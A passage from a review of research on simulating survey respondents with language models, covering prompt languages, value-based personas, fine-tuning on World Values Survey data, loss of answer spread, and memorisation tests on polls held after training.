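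Two further tests by Kwok and colleagues help explain why. When they assigned the languages to countries at random, the results were also poor. But when they assigned a language at random to each simulated person, the results were about as good as when everyone had the same language. Each language apparently shifts the model's answers somewhat. If all Greeks answer in Greek and all Italians in Italian, these shifts become part of the simulated difference between Greece and Italy. Mixing the languages within each country spreads the shifts evenly, so they largely cancel when researchers compare countries.

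GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones handle these languages much better, but the language of the prompt can still distort comparisons between countries. A researcher who translates the prompts should also run them in English and check whether the ranking of countries changes.

### Adding real answers to other questions

If a model knows little about a population, a researcher can put the missing information in the prompt. Jian and colleagues added the share of real respondents who gave each answer to three other World Values Survey questions. For example, to predict how important family is to young, fairly well-off Ethiopians, they told the model how the same group had rated the importance of friends, religion and work, including that all of the group's respondents had called religion very important.

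The researchers tried four ways of choosing the three questions. In the simplest, they chose questions that shared words with the target question. This made all nine models more even across the 59 countries and eight of them more accurate. For GLM-4-9B, the coefficient of variation fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255, and average accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768.

The countries that the model had simulated worst improved, and poorer countries gained the most. The published gaps and ratios imply that accuracy in GLM-4-9B's worst country rose from about 0.66 to 0.71, while accuracy in its best stayed at about 0.80. The coefficient of variation also fell when calculated from error instead of accuracy, from 0.138 to about 0.084.

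The information helped less when the model had a larger part in choosing it. In one method, the model wrote a short expansion of the target question, and the researchers searched for questions similar to the expanded version. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy from 0.539 to 0.573 but made the results much less even, with a coefficient of variation of 0.0716 instead of 0.0446. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions shaped the search, so the search found questions that supported the answer the model already tended to give. For Mexicans' trust in people of other nationalities, for instance, the word-matching method moved Qwen2.5-7B's predictions towards the real answers, and the expanded search moved them back.

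Repeating the experiment on the ISSP gave similar results. With the word-matching method, the nine models' average accuracy in 20 countries rose from 0.598 to 0.648, and the average coefficient of variation fell from about 0.040 to 0.024.

The study's design may make the method look better than it is. The answers in the prompt came from the same people whose other answers served as the test. Some groups had little more than ten members, so if the survey happened to reach unusually devout Ethiopians, the answers in the prompt would have reflected that too. Jian and colleagues also didn't compare the models with a statistical method that used the same three questions, which might have predicted the missing answers as well or better, as data from neighbouring countries did in Wang's study.

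### Personas built from people's values

Abels and colleagues put real answers into the prompt in a different way. They turned individual World Values Survey respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map into short descriptions of each person's beliefs. To simulate Moldova, for example, they drew Moldovans from the survey, gave the model one person's description at a time and averaged the predictions. They tested the method on 35 other questions.

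When the prompt described a person's values, the models predicted countries' average answers more accurately than with a country label or a demographic profile, for most combinations of model and country. Accuracy improved most in countries that the models had simulated badly, such as Ghana, so the gap in accuracy between them and Britain narrowed considerably. Adding nationality to the description of values made only a modest difference. Much of the gain came from the first few personas, which keeps the number of model calls low.

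If a prompt stated only that someone opposed homosexuality, the model might also give that person conservative views on taxes or the army. Abels and colleagues therefore had another model write descriptions that discouraged such conclusions. These worked better than descriptions that did not, and better than a plain list of the respondent's survey answers as examples.

The models could have succeeded in Ghana without having learned much about Ghanaians. If religious people trust churches more almost everywhere, a model can predict a group's trust in churches from how religious the group is. This makes the method promising for countries with little text online, but it would fail for questions where values and opinions are linked differently than elsewhere. The usefulness of each description varied. The one that measured whether people put economic security or self-expression first improved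 predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

Some of the test questions were also close to the information in the prompt, which makes their answers easier to predict than opinions on an unrelated subject. The ten questions behind the map include happiness, the importance of God and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The test questions include life satisfaction, the importance of religion and whether divorce is justifiable.

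Value-based personas still produced answers that varied too little. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more probable. But this can also change the average. Suppose a model gives the four points of a scale probabilities of 1, 4, 90 and 5 percent, for an average of 2.99. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to about 7, 14, 64 and 15 percent and lowers the average to 2.88. Abels and colleagues correct this with

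q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β · r_k),

where p_k is the original probability of answer k, q_k is the new one, r_k is the answer's number on the scale and T is the temperature. They choose β so that the average returns to its original value. In the example, the result is roughly 5, 11, 65 and 19 percent. The answers are more varied, but the average is again 2.99. This brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to the real one, though it can't correct an average that was wrong to begin with.

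Both this method and the one used by Jian and colleagues need survey data from the target country. They can extend an existing survey to new questions, but they can't replace a country's first survey. Choosing the temperature also requires human responses, because Abels and colleagues set it for each question using the responses to the other questions.

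## Experiments that change the training, including countries left out

To replace a country's first survey, a model would have to learn from other countries' answers. Researchers test whether this works by fine-tuning a model on survey results from some countries, then checking its predictions for countries left out of the training.

### Training on 46 countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven open models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries. They held out eight African countries and 11 countries with medium GDP, such as Peru, Greece and Malaysia. Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups, so the total is 17.

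The researchers asked the models how someone from a named country would answer a question, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer option. They trained the models on 150 questions, mostly about social values, trust and migration, and kept about 60 on politics for testing.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Cao and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

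loss = Σ h · log(h / s), summed over the options,

where h is the share of people who chose an option and s is the model's probability for it. The loss is 0 when the two distributions match. Suppose people split 60 to 40. If the model predicts 50 to 50, the loss is 0.02. If it predicts 90 to 10, the loss is 0.31, about 15 times as large, although the error in percentage points is only three times as large. Training with this loss therefore strongly discourages a model from giving almost no probability to an answer that many people choose.

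### New countries and new questions

The table shows results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The scores are 1 − JSD, so higher is better. "Trained questions" are questions the model saw during fine-tuning, paired with other countries' answers. In the rows marked "random country", the prompt named a randomly chosen country instead of the right one.

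| Model | Training countries, new questions | African countries, trained questions | African countries, new questions | Medium-GDP countries, trained questions | Medium-GDP countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before fine-tuning | 0.749 | 0.768 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.770 |
| Base, fine-tuned, random country | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.751 | 0.837 | 0.770 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.781 |
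| Instruction-tuned, before fine-tuning | 0.585 | 0.650 | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.584 |
| Instruction-tuned, fine-tuned, random country | 0.756 | 0.826 | 0.751 | 0.833 | 0.764 |
| Instruction-tuned, fine-tuned | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.890 | 0.784 |

Fine-tuning improved predictions for held-out countries, and leaving a country out seems to have made little difference to accuracy. On new questions, none of the seven models scored lower for the held-out African countries than for the countries it had trained on. But all seven did slightly worse for the African countries by Wasserstein distance (0.080 against 0.073 for the instruction-tuned Llama), so leaving a country out may reduce accuracy slightly.

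New questions were harder for the Llama models than new countries were. For the African countries, fine-tuning raised the base model's score by 0.090 on trained questions but by only 0.014 on new ones. The instruction-tuned model improved a lot on new questions too, but it started far below the base model and ended only slightly above it. Much of its gain probably came from correcting the overconfidence that instruction tuning introduced. For three models that DeepSeek built from Qwen, new questions were not consistently harder.

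The fine-tuned models also did better on a survey they had not seen, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. The instruction-tuned Llama's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the held-out medium-GDP countries.

### How much did the models learn about countries?

Most of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. On the questions used in training, fine-tuning raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score for the African countries by 0.231. With a random country in the prompt, the score was still 0.176 higher than before fine-tuning, about three-quarters of the full gain. A prompt with no country might have done better than one with a random country, since a random name can mislead the model.

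The models became more sensitive to the country label after fine-tuning. Averaged over all seven models and all the tests, naming the right country instead of a random one raised the score by about 0.005 before fine-tuning and 0.026 after. But both Llama models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do.

A researcher could also use the average answer from the training countries, without a language model. Cao and colleagues report that this baseline scored only 0.509 for the African countries on trained questions, far below the fine-tuned models. On a question with two options, the baseline would score about 0.51 if, for example, everyone in a country chose an option that only 30 percent of people elsewhere chose. African countries surely don't differ that much from the rest of the world on a typical question, so the reported score is hard to believe. The fine-tuned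 Llama also scored 0.826 when given a random country's name, which left it able to do little more than give typical answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning beats reusing other countries' results.

The models may have partly learned the layout of the questionnaire. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the instruction-tuned Llama's score for the African countries on trained questions fell from 0.881 to 0.820. Naming a random country caused a slightly smaller drop.

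Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, similarly argue that conventional fine-tuning mostly fits the answer distributions in the training data. Their method also trains the model on how answers change from one background to another. Simulating a new country requires this knowledge, because the researcher already has the other countries' averages and needs to know how the new country differs from them. On five public surveys, the method reduced the real data needed by 53 to 69 percent.

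### How far "unseen" reaches

Withholding the African countries' answers during fine-tuning didn't remove what the models had already learned about those countries in pretraining. Llama 3 came out in 2024, after the World Values Survey had published its results, so its pretraining data may have included those results, and fine-tuning may have taught it to use them.

Many held-out countries also resemble countries in the training set. For example, Czechia is similar to Slovakia, New Zealand to Australia, Greece to Cyprus, and Malaysia to Singapore. Four of the eight African countries (Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) share a language and a majority religion with Jordan and Iraq, which were in the training set.

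Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are a stricter test, because the training set contained no country from sub-Saharan Africa. The fine-tuned models did well there on questions they had been trained on. In Ethiopia and Nigeria, they identified the most common answer almost 80 percent of the time, the best results among the African countries. On new questions, accuracy fell sharply, particularly in Egypt and Tunisia, even though the training set included similar countries.

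High accuracy in Ethiopia doesn't show that the models learned Ethiopians' views in particular, though, since the most common answer there may also be the most common elsewhere. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a global dataset for training models on human values, addresses this problem by testing two Qwen2.5 models on Brazil instead of India. Brazil is further from the global average, so a model can't improve there just by giving more average answers. Training on the dataset reduced the models' error for Brazil by 6 to 7 percent.

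### Training on individuals in ten countries

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, trained models on individual answers instead of national results, using World Values Survey respondents from ten countries. They tested the models in eight countries left out of training: Australia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. Each prompt described a person by 11 traits, including country, religion, income and education. The model reasoned about how those traits might affect the answer, then chose one option. Training rewarded choices that matched the real person's answer.

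In the held-out countries, training raised the accuracy of four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, by 16.2, 10.7, 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points. The table shows more detailed results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The distribution error is based on Wasserstein distance, so lower is better.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distribution error before | Distribution error after |
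|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of people, training countries | 36.2% | 49.0% | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| New countries | 36.9% | 48.4% | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| New questions | 34.3% | 36.3% | 0.215 | 0.210 |

Accuracy rose almost as much in new countries as in the training countries, but by only 2 points on new questions. The error in the distribution of answers fell by only 7 percent in new countries, compared with 23 percent in the training countries. This second result matters more for estimating answer shares in an unsurveyed country.

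Zhu and colleagues conclude that people's values depend largely on personal traits that have similar effects across countries. That could be true, but a model could also have gained accuracy by learning the most common answer to each of the 16 training questions. The study doesn't compare the models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

The choice of training data also favoured predictable answers. Zhu and colleagues wanted the model to learn from groups that agree, so they discarded answers to a question when people with identical profiles disagreed on it. But only about a third of the samples shared a profile with another, so most "groups" were single people, and the filter kept their answers. Where people did disagree, the filter removed the variation that a simulated sample needs to reproduce.

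In an experiment described earlier, fine-tuned models reproduced the relationships between answers in European Social Survey countries left out of training. That result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar populations, because most European countries have close neighbours in the same survey.

### Adding text in six languages

Researchers can also train a model on additional ordinary text instead of survey answers. This tests more directly whether a shortage of text causes inaccurate simulations, because they change the amount of text while keeping the countries the same.

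Jian and colleagues used SambaLingo, a set of public models each made by training Llama-2-7B further on English mixed with one other language. They tested the Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Turkish versions on 12 countries where people speak those languages. To make the comparison fair, they gave the original model and the six versions the same instruction tuning.

Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, but the gains were small and uneven. For the Arabic-speaking countries, accuracy rose by about 1.6 percent on average, a gain of about 0.01 if accuracy starts at 0.64. It rose by 3.4 percent in Morocco and 0.9 percent in Egypt but fell by 1.2 percent in Jordan. Accuracy also fell on some questions in languages where the average improved.

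One likely reason is that Arabic training text is not necessarily about Jordan. Arabic is used in countries with different politics and customs, and the text may contain much more about some of them than others. Adding text in a language could therefore widen the gaps between the countries that use it.

The gains might also come from extra training in general rather than from the particular language. Testing the Thai version on Turkey, for instance, would help to distinguish these two explanations. If it raised accuracy for Turkey as much as the Turkish version did, the language of the text would matter little.

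### Preference training

Developers usually also train assistants on pairs of replies, teaching them to favour the one that raters preferred. Jian and colleagues trained five models this way and tested them on 59 countries. They used two training methods and two sets of ratings, one from people and one from a GPT model.

Preference training did not make most models more accurate, and in most cases evenness stayed the same or got worse. Training on human ratings usually preserved accuracy better than training on GPT ratings, but it did not consistently improve evenness.

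This isn't surprising, because the ratings concerned how an assistant should reply to users, not what people in different countries think. Preference training based on survey answers might still help.

### When accuracy rises and spread falls

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried preference training on real survey answers and found that it improved accuracy but made simulated people more alike. The study covers five Western countries (Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven non-Western ones (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). Ziaei trained on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested on six others. All 12 countries were in the training data, so the study does not test whether the results hold for countries left out of training.

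Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, covering their age, sex, country, religion, social trust and position on the two scales of the cultural map. To measure spread, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of simulated answers by that of human answers for each question in each country, then averaged the results. This deviation ratio is 1 when simulated answers are as spread out as real ones and 0 when all simulated respondents give the same answer.

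Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B and three stages of Tulu 3, a series of assistants trained from it, to find out when spread disappears. The last row shows the second Tulu stage after fine-tuning on the survey.

| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Deviation ratio, Western countries | Deviation ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
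| Tulu 3 after preference training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained Tulu 3, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, caused most of the harm. It halved the spread of answers while hardly changing accuracy, and opened a gap between Western and other countries. General preference training restored a little of the spread. Fine-tuning on the survey then raised accuracy by 8 points but reduced the spread again, especially outside the West.

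Nigeria was the most extreme case, with a deviation ratio of 0.11 after survey fine-tuning, compared with 0.73 for the United States. Yet the model matched 60.9 percent of Nigerians' answers and 53.1 percent of Americans'. A researcher who looked only at the match rate would conclude that the model simulates Nigerians better than Americans.

Ziaei suggests that the gap may arise because models have seen less text about non-Western populations, but part of it could also arise because opinion is more one-sided in some countries. Suppose a model estimates how likely each person is to say yes, then gives the likelier answer. If the probabilities range from 60 to 90 percent in one country, every simulated person says yes and the deviation ratio is 0. If they range from 35 to 65 percent in another, the answers include both yes and no. The model would show far more spread in the second country even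 if its estimates were equally accurate in both.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the base model answered in the same way and showed no gap. Ziaei also estimates that an ideal predictor giving one answer per description would have a deviation ratio of about 0.31 on average, and Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya all fell below that. But the pattern didn't hold for a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which had a gap of at most 0.08 before fine-tuning on the survey and none after supervised fine-tuning on it.

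One test question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The fine-tuned Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated people. The real average was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which had no survey fine-tuning, also gave the same answer for everyone, so the problem may come partly from training assistants to avoid offensive statements.

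### Can the spread be recovered?

Ziaei's main tests always used the model's most probable answer, which tends to reduce spread. But sampling answers according to the model's own probabilities hardly helped. It changed only 3.7 percent of the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers and raised the deviation ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The model was far too confident in its most probable answers, which were wrong about 42 percent of the time. If its probabilities had matched how people really answer, sampling would have changed about that share of its answers.

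Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward equal to the share of people in the country who gave the same answer as the model. This made the simulation worse, and the deviation ratio fell to 0.21. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for match rates.

In a test on part of the data, Ziaei also replaced about 5 percent of the Tulu model's answers with answers from the original Qwen model. This raised the average deviation ratio from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. But the Qwen model was much less accurate, so some of the recovered spread was probably noise.

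*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity in tests on 14 countries. The models included one fine-tuned on the World Values Survey and another fine-tuned on the same survey without its data from the United States and Australia.

### Do the two main studies conflict?

Cao and colleagues found that survey fine-tuning improves simulated answers, while Ziaei found that it removes variation. Both can be right because they measured different things. Suppose half of a country's people answer 4 on a 10-point scale and half answer 6. Before training, half of the simulated people answer 7 and half answer 9. After training, they all answer 5. The Wasserstein distance improves from 3 points to 1, but the deviation ratio worsens from 1 to 0. Ziaei's fine-tuning likewise reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55 while reducing the spread.

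The training also differed. Cao and colleagues trained models to reproduce the share of people giving each answer, so a model that put all its probability on one answer would have had a large loss. Ziaei's preference training taught the model to favour one respondent's answer over another's, which doesn't similarly penalise it for making the other answer improbable. Cao and colleagues also studied how much answers differ between countries, not between people within a country, so their results don't show whether their method preserved the spread that Ziaei measured.

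Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide evidence that fine-tuning need not remove the spread in a model's answers. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on individual answers to the World Values Survey and two American surveys. They measured spread by the chance that two answers to the same question from the same demographic group match. If people split 60 to 40 between two options, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model splits 90 to 10, the chance is 0.82, so the model's answers match about 1.6 times as often as people's.

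Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and all three did worst on the World Values Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model and survey. Smaller training sets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1, and one model that started close to the human level reached 2.2 before falling back.

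Skobelev and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, while Ziaei's main tests used only the most probable answer. Ziaei also tested random sampling, but not on the model with supervised fine-tuning, where sampling might have helped more. But Skobelev and colleagues report the typical ratio across thousands of question and group combinations, which could hide a collapse in a country such as Nigeria.

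They also prove that a model with a low enough loss can't have badly wrong diversity:

|chance of a match in the model − chance of a match among people| ≤ √(KL divergence).

This is the same KL divergence that Cao and colleagues used as their loss. If it is 0.01, the model's chance of a match is off by at most 0.10. This bound applies only to populations whose divergence is known to be small. Nobody can calculate the divergence for a country without survey answers, and a low value in the training countries doesn't guarantee a low one elsewhere.

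## Tests on polls and elections that came after training

Most of the surveys discussed so far were public before the models finished training, so the models may have recalled some of the results. Testing the models on polls and elections held after their training cutoff rules this out.

### How published results inflate accuracy

A model that recalls some results exactly can look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a model's predictions are normally about as accurate as a random sample of 30 people. If it has memorised the exact figures for nine out of ten test questions, its average squared error falls to a tenth of its usual level, and it appears to be as accurate as a sample of 300, even though it still only matches a sample of 30 on new questions.

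Memorisation can also make accuracy look uneven across countries. If the same model had memorised American results but none from Ghana, it would appear ten times better at simulating Americans than Ghanaians.

Asking a model what it remembers can't establish whether a survey's data was in its training data. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published answer shares in the 2022 General Social Survey, but only if they recalled them. All three replied that they didn't in each of ten attempts per question. But a model may be wrong about its own memory, and the test doesn't rule out that individual respondents' answers were in the training data.

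In the 125-country climate study, Powdthavee and Geiger used four models. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, four months before the survey's results were published, while the other three models' data ended after publication. If those three had memorised the results, they should have had smaller errors than GPT-4o mini. Claude and Llama did, but Gemini, which had the latest cutoff, had the largest errors of the four. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, since the models differ in many other ways.

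### Sixteen models on older surveys and new polls

In December 2026, Bang and colleagues published the largest test on later polls. They tested sixteen models from six developers on 961 questions from seven older survey programmes and 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The models could not search the web. In each prompt, the researchers described a population and asked what percentage of it chose each answer. For the three smallest models, they instead took the probability the model assigned to each answer option and rescaled it.

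When prompted for their training cutoffs, the GPT models output dates between June 2024 and August 2025, and the Claude models output June 2026. These dates can be wrong, but even the latest is about three months before the first new poll.

The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on the older surveys and 7 to 49 on the new polls. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on both. A poll of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a poll of 49 about 14. The models' ranking was almost the same on both sets of questions (rank correlation 0.98), so memorisation is not the main reason larger models do better.

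Bang and colleagues then fixed their method and repeated the test on 126 questions from two later US polls. The eleven GPT and Claude models were worth 12 to 33 respondents.

On the older surveys, simply using another population's real answer to the same question was worth about 10 respondents, more than any of the five open models. More elaborate prompting did not consistently help. Averaging the answers of sixteen simulated people, instead of asking the model for percentages, lowered the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 from 23.2 to 22.0 respondents and raised that of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 7.0 to 7.5.

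A model can't recall the results of a poll taken after its training, but it may recall earlier answers to the same question. In a set of weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 75 respondents on questions that the pollster repeated within five weeks, and 28 on questions asked only once. Repeated questions often have a long published history. In the main test, however, leaving out 16 regularly repeated questions, such as presidential approval, lowered the model's worth on the new polls only from 49 respondents to 48.

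### Signs of memorisation

The table shows how many respondents each of these is worth: a prediction of equal shares for every answer, a model with 7 billion parameters (OLMo-3-7B), and the two best models. The last two columns show a model's worth divided by that of the equal-shares prediction. OpinionQA is a set of questions from Pew's surveys of Americans.

| Survey | Equal shares | OLMo-3-7B | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | OLMo ÷ equal shares | Fable ÷ equal shares |
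|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 7.3 | 8 | 56 | 345 | 1.1 | 47 |
| OpinionQA (US) | 3.0 | 8 | 38 | 79 | 2.7 | 26 |
| European Social Survey | 7.3 | 9 | 36 | 45 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| ISSP | 5.1 | 7 | 25 | 27 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Afrobarometer | 3.5 | 5 | 16 | 17 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Latinobarómetro | 5.5 | 5 | 17 | 17 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 3.5 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| New polls, US | 4.6 | 6 | 44 | 54 | 1.3 | 12 |
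| New polls, eight other countries | 7.2 | 9 | 27 | 44 | 1.3 | 6.1 |

Claude Fable 5.2's predictions on the General Social Survey were worth 345 respondents, a figure that stands out and that Bang and colleagues take as a possible sign of memorisation. The figure is based on only 21 questions, so a few lucky predictions could have raised it. But another of their results supports their suspicion. On a different set of questions from the same survey, using the real results from 2016 and 2018 to predict those from 2021 and 2022 was worth only 75 respondents. If the two sets of questions are about equally predictable, knowing older results would not be enough to reach 345, so the model probably recalled some of the target results.

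The model may also have memorised some OpinionQA results. Its squared error on OpinionQA was 26 times smaller than the error from giving every answer an equal share, but only 12 times smaller on new US polls. The ratio barely differed between the European Social Survey (6.2) and new polls outside the United States (6.1). These comparisons are rough because the questions differ and the new polls outside the United States include Canada and Australia.

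### The gap widens as models improve

OLMo-3-7B was worth 8 respondents on OpinionQA, which covers Americans, and 5 on Afrobarometer, which covers Africans. Claude Fable 5.2, the stronger model, was worth 79 and 17, which is about ten times as many on OpinionQA but only about three and a half times as many on Afrobarometer.

A ratio can exaggerate such a change, so it helps to convert these figures into margins of error. Polls of 8 and 5 people have margins of about 35 and 44 percentage points, a difference of 9. Polls of 79 and 17 people have margins of about 11 and 24, a difference of 13. The gap between Americans and Africans therefore widened on this scale too, but the gap between Europeans and Africans narrowed from about 11 points for the small model to 9 for the large one.

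Memorisation may not be the only reason for the wider gap between Americans and Africans, although larger models memorise more and American results appear more often online. The stronger model also gained more for Americans in the new polls, whose results the models can't have seen. Compared with equal shares, OLMo-3-7B did about equally well in the United States and the other eight countries (1.3 in both), while Claude Fable 5.2 did about twice as well in the United States (12 against 6.1). The American questions may also have been easier to predict, because most of the new polls were about politics around the US midterm elections, which get enormous coverage.

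Ziems and colleagues provide more controlled evidence that greater model capability improves simulations of some populations more than others. They trained 85 models on web text, using different amounts of computing power. Performance on most simulation tasks improved quickly with more computing power, particularly for populations well represented in English web text, but improved less reliably where relevant text was scarce. Unlike the models that Bang and colleagues compared, these all had the same architecture and training text, so differences in developers' data can't explain the pattern.

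### How much of the gap comes from the questions?

As noted earlier, a model's worth (V/G, where V measures how divided people's answers are and G is the model's squared error) depends partly on the questions. V is the same for every method on the same questions, so dividing a model's worth by that of equal shares cancels it:

(V / G of model) / (V / G of equal shares) = G of equal shares / G of model.

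The result is the squared error of equal shares divided by the model's squared error. A value of 5, for example, means the model's squared error is one-fifth as large.

This division largely closes the gap between Europe and Africa. The ratio of Claude Fable 5.2's worth on the European Social Survey to its worth on Afrobarometer falls from 2.6 (45 against 17) to 1.3 (6.2 against 4.9). For OLMo-3-7B, the European advantage disappears. Equal shares do unusually well on the European survey, probably because many of its questions use scales from 0 to 10, on which answers spread out.

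The gap between the United States and Africa grows from 4.6 times on the raw figures (79 respondents against 17) to 5.4 times after the division, because equal shares do slightly worse on OpinionQA than on Afrobarometer. Latin America also looks worse than Africa after the division, although Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 17 respondents in both.

Dividing by the score of a guess that gives every answer an equal share corrects only roughly for difficulty. If 95 percent of people in every country say that family is very important, equal shares are far from the truth, but almost any model will predict the answer. A survey with many such questions gives high ratios even if the model knows little about the country. Another country's real answers to the same questions would be a better baseline.

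### No test where text is scarce

The new polls can't show how well models simulate populations with little online text. Of the 250 questions, 149 come from the United States, 37 from the United Kingdom, 28 from Australia and 16 from Canada. France, Germany, Denmark, Spain and Italy have four each. All nine countries are rich and Western, and 92 percent of the questions come from countries where English is the main language.

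The figures for Africa and Latin America therefore rest on surveys that the models may have seen in training. Hu and colleagues took SimBench's Latinobarómetro questions, for instance, from the 2023 survey, which took place before the reported cutoffs of all the GPT and Claude models. If the models memorised some of those results, their worth on new questions of the same kind would be lower than the table suggests, and Claude Fable 5.2's worth of 17 may be too high an estimate for a future Latin American survey.

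The test on Chad suggested earlier would be fairer. Researchers could already run it, because some of the GPT models have reported training cutoffs that fall before Afrobarometer's first survey there.

### Predictions fixed before the survey

Publishing the predictions before anyone answers the questions is even better. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this with a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They simulated 1,271 real people, using each person's background and answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered for these simulated respondents 22 questions due to be added to the survey in 2026. The researchers registered the predictions and their planned analysis in July 2026, before the new survey began, and 1,161 people later answered it.

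The simulation predicted fairly well which questions would have high or low average answers (rank correlation 0.71). Two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers reached a correlation of about 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical prediction missed the real average by 0.06.

Memorisation doesn't explain the result. The model might have seen earlier answers to ten of the questions, which had also appeared in the 2024 survey, but the correlation was higher, at 0.80, on the other 12.

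The spread of answers was much less accurate. The simulated and real distributions differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85 percent of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real ones. The simulation also overestimated how much residents knew. It predicted that 4 percent would know nothing about Homeland, a neighbourhood of Baltimore, but 56 percent of real residents said they knew nothing about it.

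These errors show that memorisation isn't the only reason a simulation's accuracy can be overestimated. Bafna and colleagues found the largest errors on questions about local conditions, such as how many neighbours people know by name, even though the study covered an American city, Baltimore, and the model had hundreds of answers from each person. Local questions may be even harder in places the model has learned less about and where it has no earlier survey to use.

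Any survey that adds questions could use the same design. If Afrobarometer or the World Values Survey shared its next questionnaire before fieldwork, researchers could register predictions for dozens of countries and see where the models fail.

### Why agreement between models is no check

Models mostly make the same mistakes, so a researcher without human answers to compare against can't trust a result just because several models agree on it.

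Suppose two models have the same average squared error, G, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their predictions gives a squared error of

(G + G + 2ρG) / 4 = G(1 + ρ) / 2,

so it multiplies their worth by 2/(1 + ρ). If the errors are unrelated, the average of two models worth 20 respondents each is worth 40. If the correlation is 0.8, it is worth only 22.

Bang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 between GPT and Claude models of similar strength. Across all pairs of models, adding the second model typically raised the better model's worth by only 2.7 percent, about as much as running the same model twice. On the older surveys, the sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. On the new polls, they were worth 50, compared with 49 for the best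 model.

The two best models' estimates were also much closer to each other than to the true figures. When the best model missed an answer share by more than 5 percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that, without web search, all the models draw on largely the same public record and lack the same information.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) examined how such shared errors vary across countries. Six models, including GPT-4o, answered 60 questions from GlobalOpinionQA as random people from 12 countries, among them Kenya, Pakistan, Germany and the United States. About 58 percent of the variation in error was common to the models. Most of this common error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in comparisons between countries. But errors that the models shared and that differed between countries made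 up 21 percent of the total. These errors make simulations less accurate in some countries than others, and comparing models with each other can't reveal them.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that a prediction may be inaccurate. Zerhoudi compared predictions that were more than 10 percentage points off with predictions that were not. If disagreement were no help, models would disagree more about the less accurate prediction in half of these comparisons. They did so in 71 percent of comparisons for a single country's answer share and 87 percent for the difference between two countries.

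Agreement among the models was a much weaker sign of accuracy. Where the human data were precise enough to judge, about 64 percent of the simulated differences between countries were off by more than 10 points. After Zerhoudi removed the 20 percent of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, about 55 percent of the rest were still that far off. Newer models are more accurate, but Bang and colleagues' results show that they also share most of their errors with one another.

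### The 2024 European Parliament elections

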